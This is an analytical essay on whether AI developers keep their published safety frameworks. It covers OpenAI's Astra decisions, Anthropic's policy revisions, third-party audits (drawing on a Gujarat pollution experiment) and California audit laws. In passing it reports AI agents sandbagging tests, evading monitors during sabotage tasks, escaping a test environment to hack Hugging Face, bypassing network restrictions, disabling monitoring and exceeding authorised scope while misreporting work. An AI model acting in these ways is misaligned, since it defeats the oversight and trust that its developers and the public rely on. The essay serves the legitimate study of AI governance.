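The omission hardly matters for cyber offence, because OpenAI announced that Astra is at the Critical level, and anyone who compares the two documents can work out that it belongs in Tier 3. The accusation is also weak for manipulation, because OpenAI never defined any tiers for it. OpenAI considers manipulation easier to handle by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand.

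The Midas Project has a much stronger case on loss of control. The *Preparedness Framework* has no levels for it, and OpenAI had published relevant evidence. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when instructed to, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Tier 2 describes a model that can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". Astra arguably meets this description, though one could also argue that it does not, because it evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks only some of the time. OpenAI also found that Astra respects security restrictions better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tiers mainly concern what a model is able to do. Assigning Astra a tier could have shown readers how OpenAI weighed these findings.

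An assessment under the older *Preparedness Framework* is not a full substitute for one under the governance framework, because the two define severe harm differently. The governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at thousands of casualties. A model that could help someone kill 200 people would therefore count under the first definition but could fall short of the second.

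Whether OpenAI departed from its framework depends on what its staff did internally. If they assigned tiers and recorded them in an unpublished model report, OpenAI may have followed the letter of the framework. If they assigned none for loss of control and did not explain why, OpenAI departed from the framework without saying so. The published documents are compatible with both possibilities, and OpenAI could settle the matter by adding a four-row table to each system card.

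An earlier dispute was about one ambiguous rule. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with High cyber capability, without safeguards that the *Preparedness Framework* required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that it needed the extra safeguards only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. The framework's table mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but not in the column of safeguards, which calls for protection against misalignment before any large-scale internal use.

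The Midas Project's reading is therefore closer to the text, though OpenAI's is not absurd, because a safeguard against a risk may be unnecessary where the risk is absent. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous and explained its interpretation in the safety report it released with the model, so if this was a departure, it was disclosed. However, a company that first interprets an ambiguous rule on the day of a release can always choose the reading that permits it. NASA's booster manager did something similar with the motor's 40°F limit the night before Challenger's launch.

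### The first model at the Critical level

The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* was in force throughout the Astra decisions of 2026. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal. At that level, the only instruction in the framework's table is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became that capable.

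The following sequence comes from a series of posts in which OpenAI described its response to Astra, starting with *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller-scale training went on |
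| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow down development as its framework required. However, the framework uses the word "halt", and OpenAI never announced a complete halt.

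The two-week pause is limited evidence that OpenAI complied with its framework, because outsiders cannot tell whether the framework alone would have led it to pause. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause followed that incident and covered only some training for Astra. OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra's possible capabilities as reasons for slowing down in August.

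OpenAI could argue that it had not yet designated Astra as Critical in August, but the framework requires extra safeguards even for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI also says in the governance framework that, as a precaution, it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

The second, more technical defence is that the halt applies until OpenAI has specified adequate standards, which may happen well before it has met them. OpenAI announced stricter controls together with its finding on 7 August, so in principle the halt could have ended as soon as it began. This is hard to reconcile with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), in which OpenAI wrote that it had spent the weeks since the Hugging Face incident defining stronger requirements and starting to implement them. None of its announcements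 identified a particular set of controls as the Critical standard.

On the ordinary meaning of "halt", the smaller-scale work that continued in August was probably a disclosed departure, since OpenAI told the public about the work but did not call it a departure. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI followed the letter of the rule, but a rule that a company can satisfy by writing a list of controls gives little protection. However, OpenAI reported that many tasks involving Astra remained paused on 18 August, and that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. A company that kept a framework purely for show would be unlikely to accept those delays or use that much computing power.

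The decision to release Astra is harder to check, because it depended on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers also screen what the model does, so the remaining 8.5% is not the overall failure rate, but it is far above the 1% that Stelling and colleagues suggested as a measurable standard.

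OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, to see whether they would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The strength of the evidence from Astra's result depends on the number of tests. After 50 tests without an attempt, a true rate as high as nearly 6% would still be plausible at the usual 95% level, and after 500, about 0.6%. The tests also took place in a simulated environment, which a capable model may recognise as a test.

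OpenAI restricted what most users could do with the model. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to a programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. These restrictions were substantial and make the release easier to defend, but there is no published standard for judging whether they were enough.

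OpenAI made these decisions under a framework it had expected to revise beforehand. It had stated only an expectation, so it did not break a promise. On 18 August it wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a problem for any framework built on capability thresholds, since an underestimated model receives weaker safeguards.

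Six weeks later the rewriting was still unfinished. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, and said it was working on a framework to codify this. So far the announced changes are stricter than the old rules, unlike the revisions that permitted cracked turbine blades on the space shuttle. But if OpenAI writes the Critical standard only after releasing a Critical model, it will know which standard that model can meet.

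The April 2025 revision had loosened at least some rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing High-risk models with suitable precautions. The change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI had already taken safeguards into account when scoring risk. A dangerous but well-protected model could have counted as medium under the old rules, so they might not have forbidden Astra's release. OpenAI listed key changes in the new version, but the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the list because it was incomplete.

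The current framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's careless release if it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. OpenAI did not invoke this exception in its announcements about Astra.

In August, while OpenAI was evaluating Astra, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial a day later. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

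In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether a team still connects their work. Neither version would by itself breach the framework, which assigns the review of test results to the Safety Advisory Group, but someone still has to produce those results. If OpenAI did reorganise that work at the end of July, it did so about a week before concluding that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether the evaluation suffered.

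### A model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", when a model gives up on a task because it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

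Jain cited no published criterion, and the *Preparedness Framework* contains none that would clearly have decided the matter. Its closest provision concerns models that might cause severe harm on their own. OpenAI can argue that such a model is safe because it consistently follows instructions that rule out the harm. A model that exceeds its authority undermines this argument, but the framework sets no limit on how often a model may do so. The "bar" may have been an exact pass mark in an internal test or what managers thought acceptable. In the post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI gave the model as an example of holding back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

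The available evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI held the model back on managers' judgement. Delaying a flagship model is expensive, which is some reason to believe the stated concern. But a model that exceeds its instructions and reports poorly on its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have delayed it for commercial reasons alone. The delay complied with the framework, which never obliges OpenAI to release anything. Releasing the model might have complied too, so this case is weak evidence about whether the framework constrains OpenAI.

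OpenAI had stopped work on similar grounds a few days earlier. On 20 September a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework* do not specify a pause after such an incident. OpenAI's practice was stricter than its published rule, and looking only for broken promises would miss cases like this.

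OpenAI could turn some of its existing tests into a release criterion. It ran Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company could promise not to release a model that receives more flags than its predecessor, and publish the counts each time. The measure would need some independent check, because a model could receive fewer flags just by hiding its misbehaviour better, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

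xAI did publish a number. In its framework of August 2025, it ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. *Model Republic* replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. The number did not stop the release, but it made the conflict obvious to outsiders, who cannot make a similar comparison for GPT-6.1 Astra.

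Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity threshold is more precise than "sufficiently minimize", but the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that others cannot verify OpenAI's published values because the company calculated them with internal code. Pachocki acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning.

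### Anthropic's change of rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

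Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It had found that capability tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also doubted that one company could achieve the security it had envisaged for the most capable models without government help, and governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

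The argument about security is the most persuasive of these. If Anthropic believed it could not keep its promise, withdrawing it openly was better than breaking it silently later. The argument about competitors is less convincing as a reason for changing course, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and it would hurt most when rivals are close behind. The new condition also depends on Anthropic's own view of how far ahead it is.

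Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a draft of the new policy and warned that without sharp thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that would set off an alarm. Vaughan's account of the O-rings supports his worry, since each increase in damage looked acceptable compared with the last. But sharp thresholds did not prevent this gradual buildup at NASA, where managers repeatedly reinterpreted or waived them.

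This is a clear case of rule revision, and Anthropic disclosed it. The timing of an earlier, less prominent revision is more suspicious. Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of insiders from whom Anthropic's third level of security had to protect a model's weights. The old wording may have been impractical, because some employees need access to systems that handle the weights, but Anthropic relaxed it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level.

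Anthropic has also reported departures from its own policy, which few companies do. When it published a new version in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the old one and admitted that it had not fully met the letter of the policy in a few cases. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its provisional tests. In some tests, standard techniques might have slightly improved the model's performance. Anthropic judged that none of this had significantly affected safety.

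The last item may matter more than a missed deadline, because a company that fails to bring out a model's full ability may wrongly conclude that the model is below a threshold. Anthropic disclosed all of these departures only when it published its review, possibly months after some of them happened. The review is credible evidence of the faults Anthropic admitted, but weaker evidence that there were no others, because Anthropic chose what to look for and what to publish.

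After the pledge ended, Anthropic still delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, as of December 2026. According to InfoCom, the company said it had made this decision independently of any safety incident. As with OpenAI's September pause, outsiders know about the delay but have no rule for predicting when the company would slow down again.

### Internal use, dissent and timing

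Most of these comparisons concern models that companies released or considered releasing, but employees may use a model for months before any release. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only when the danger is that a model will get around human oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* covers some powerful agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, but the company promises to publish the results only for major deployments. Readers of system cards would therefore learn little about a model that only employees use.

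Internal use can matter as much as a release. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a lawsuit that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed in November. Bonta pointed out that OpenAI had reported in October that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The public knows about this only because OpenAI chose to report it.

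Disagreement inside a company is even harder to see. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees, but not the public, may request a summary of its recommendations. In its main announcements on Astra between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI did not report what the group recommended or whether anyone objected. In its post of 18 November, it said only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which is looser than the framework's statement that the group is responsible for assessing safeguards. The difference may just be careless wording. But the published record could look the same even if staff had objected to the release, as Thiokol's engineers objected to Challenger's launch.

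Public statements sometimes partly show whether testing came before the decision to release. On 1 September OpenAI stated that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, but in the same post it wrote that it was still carrying out a new wave of attempts to break them. Two days later it reported that it had run new rounds of these attempts "to validate our improvements". OpenAI may already have had enough evidence from earlier rounds, and it could have postponed the release if the new ones had gone badly. But the posts do not show when managers committed to the release, or what result would have changed their minds.

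*Model Republic* reports that users appear to have had access to an unannounced frontier model from Google for seven days while the company pointed to its evaluation of the previous model. Outsiders noticed this because the model was already in use. They have no similar way to find out whether a company set its release date before reading its own test results.

Even a state government has struggled to obtain such information. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety and developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about security incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob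 Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, describes the company's replies to subpoenas as mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and has published detailed technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the state obtains internal records, the most useful for judging the Astra decision would be the dated reports to the Safety Advisory Group and the message approving the release.

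## Whether outside audits find the gap

Courts and attorneys general can force a company to hand over its records, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Auditors can examine the records earlier if the company or the law allows it. Whether they report what they find depends partly on who hired them. The best evidence on this comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

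Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

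Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years. They randomly chose which plants would switch to it from all 473 eligible for this kind of audit around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat.

| | Existing system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
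| Payment | The plant pays whatever fee it negotiates | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | None that the auditors know of | Engineering colleges remeasure a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well readings match the rechecks |

Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some plants in the existing system without warning the auditors. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit.

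Plants knew when the auditors would visit but not when the colleges would, so some may have run their filters only for the audit. That could explain part of the difference between the two sets of readings, but not why so many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor who invents a figure has no reason to report a very low one, even for a clean plant, and a figure just under the limit attracts little attention.

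Across all pollutants, auditors in the existing system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, although some suspicious clustering remained. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. Those plants had good reason to do so, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

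### Why it mattered who chose the auditor

A simple model shows what the auditors had to weigh. Inventing the figures pays if

s + b > d × L,

where s is the money saved by not measuring, b is the future business that a satisfied client will bring, d is the chance of detection and L is the loss if caught. Under the existing system b was large, because a plant could take its business to a more lenient firm, and d was close to zero. Random assignment removed b, and the rechecks raised d.

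In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups of plants at once. These firms reported more truthfully in the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

The improvement probably did not come from the bonus alone either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper visits and sampling added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, whereas the best and worst fees in the second year differed by only 17,500 rupees. An auditor could therefore still have earned more that year by making up the numbers. Presumably many also feared losing future work if the rechecks exposed them. But the researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts support each other, since, for example, a plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody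 rechecks his readings.

### Checking the work or its paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, raised a different problem in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. He argued that auditors often check whether the organisation has a system for controlling the work, using the documents that system produces, instead of inspecting the work itself. Organisations then work to produce documents that auditors can check, and the audit reassures outsiders without telling them much about the work. For example, the Bedford jet operator's auditor approved its safety system without watching a flight. Power does not think that audits have to turn out this way, and *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) accepts that auditing can add value.

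The experiment partly answers this objection. Audits in Gujarat had become largely a ritual, as Power would have expected, but better incentives made them informative. However, these auditors were measuring something physical, which a second team could check by putting a probe in the same chimney about ten days later. If they had instead checked whether each plant kept a pollution manual and held training sessions, the rechecks might have confirmed every report while the plants went on polluting.

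An audit of an AI company could be of either kind. The auditor could rerun a sample of the attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, and compare the success rate with the one in the system card. The auditor could also compare the date of the test results with the date managers committed to a release. But an auditor who checks only that the company has a safety committee that received a report will find everything in order, even if the managers had decided on the release before the committee received it.

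### What the state laws open to inspection

US states have gone further than the federal government in regulating these companies. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists further duties. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send that office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally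 quarterly. Officials can therefore learn about models that only employees use, which system cards may not cover, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Companies can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law makes it harder to revise a rule silently, but does not prevent a company from loosening one just before a release.

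SB 53 does not require anyone to check from inside a company whether it follows its framework. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), an earlier bill that the governor vetoed contained a section on third-party audits, which legislators left out of SB 53. In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register, and from 2029 only registered auditors may audit an AI system's compliance with state law. SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher, state-approved status as independent verification organisations.

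The rules on independence are fairly strict. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, auditors may not assess their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. Their reports must describe whether the client followed its internal safety standards, which is what an outsider needs to know.

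But the client still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's existing system. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, has pointed out that such contracts can create a conflict of interest (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)). SB 813 may even increase the demand for lenient auditors. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a company that wants this protection has a reason to prefer an auditor who is unlikely to find much.

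New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

| Law | What an outsider can inspect | Who compares it with practice |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The framework and a report on each new model | State officials, mostly from what the company sends them |
| AB 1405 (California) | A register of auditors and the services they offer | A registered auditor, if the company hires one |
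| SB 813 (California) | The criteria for state approval of auditors | A state-approved auditor, if the company hires one |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The developer's published safety protocols | A new state office, which also receives incident reports |
| Illinois law | Whatever the developer or the state publishes about the audits | An independent auditor every year |

Of the three states, only Illinois makes the audit itself compulsory. Its audits could still end up like Gujarat's if developers can choose auditors who suit them.

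Much depends on how officials apply these laws. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government the means to verify their claims. The report lists choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters most for comparing promises with practice, because officials cannot verify a vague framework. The report also concludes that California needs to get better at evaluating models. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state's Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but now have a stake in it.

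### Enforcement so far

The main enforcement action to date, California's lawsuit against OpenAI, appears to rest on laws older than SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. No penalty under SB 53 has been publicly reported, but the law is less than a year old, so this is weak evidence about whether companies comply.

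The lawsuit may reveal more than the published frameworks do. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI denies stonewalling the investigation and says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. But if the two sides settle before trial, much of the evidence might remain private.

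Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless the company accepts conditions that include third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agrees, OpenAI could face compulsory outside scrutiny well before the Illinois audits begin.

### Evaluators inside the companies

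In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. These evaluators could watch managers make decisions. They might hear an engineer object to a release, or notice that managers had set the release date before the tests were finished. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a more general case for inside access. Many details of a company's safeguards have to stay confidential, so the public needs experts who can examine them in private and publish conclusions others can rely on.

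Working closely with a company can also make an evaluator less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Their own results are more encouraging, because the same auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, whereas an embedded evaluator might spend months sharing an office with the people he is judging. At Boeing, employees who were supposed to act for the regulator had plenty of access, but one of them agreed to the plan to play down MCAS.

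The pledges are voluntary, and a company could follow their wording but not their intent. To show that it had done more, it would have to disclose who selects and pays the evaluators, which meetings and records they can access, and whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval. It should also say what happens if they object to a release.

The government's follow-up is easier to trace than the follow-up inside the two companies. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to consider requiring developers to embed a state-approved verifier and have their safety frameworks independently verified (Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026)). The recommendations he released on 18 November would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, but they are proposals and do not yet bind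 anyone.

### The incentive to promise less

Auditors in Gujarat checked plants against pollution limits set by the state, an advantage that AI auditors often lack. Suppose a plant emits 200 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air. Under the state's limit of 150, an honest auditor has to report a violation. If the plant could set its own limit, it would choose 250, and the same auditor would truthfully report that it complied.

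SB 53 leaves AI companies in roughly that position, so a company's safest framework is a vague one. Better auditors strengthen this incentive because they make precise promises riskier but hardly affect vague ones. This is a reason to set minimum standards alongside audits, not to weaken the audits.

The size of the fine probably isn't the main influence. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, though a company could commit several violations. Delaying a release can cost far more, and so can a lawsuit over deceptive promises. California is asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state is challenging (Associated Press).

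Companies also have reasons to promise more. A precise commitment can reassure customers and attract employees who care about safety, and companies may hope it will persuade legislators not to impose something stricter. But these benefits are most likely to outweigh the drawbacks when the promise is easy to keep.

### Standards that companies do not write

Under California's November recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for every developer (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). ARI, an advocacy group, wants the federal government to define an adequate framework and require independent assurance that developers meet that definition. Either approach would stop a company from avoiding scrutiny by making only vague commitments.

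The main objection is that officials may choose the wrong standard. *Trust but Verify* calls this an evidence dilemma, because acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. A fixed pass mark may also become meaningless once companies train their models to do well on the test. The state could reduce both problems by updating the tests often and keeping some secret, but it would need staff who understand the models about as well as the developers do.

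A mandatory evaluation before release has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to give this job to CAISI, the federal government's centre for testing AI. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Letting CAISI block releases would strengthen the rule, but an understaffed agency could then hold up a safe model for months.

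Legislators could also copy the Gujarat reform more directly by funding auditors through a levy on developers and having a public body assign them and send another team to repeat some of their tests. Nobody has tried this with AI companies, and it would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms already audited plants and a plant's emissions were not a trade secret. There may be few evaluators who can test a frontier model and have no ties to its developer.

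The rechecks would need a different design too. If each report has a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one false report is rechecked is 89% for an auditor who files ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but only 20% for an auditor who files one. Random rechecks of whole reports would therefore do little to deter an auditor who assesses one major release a year. Repeating a few randomly chosen tests from every report would work better, since an auditor who had invented most of his results could hardly expect them all to match.
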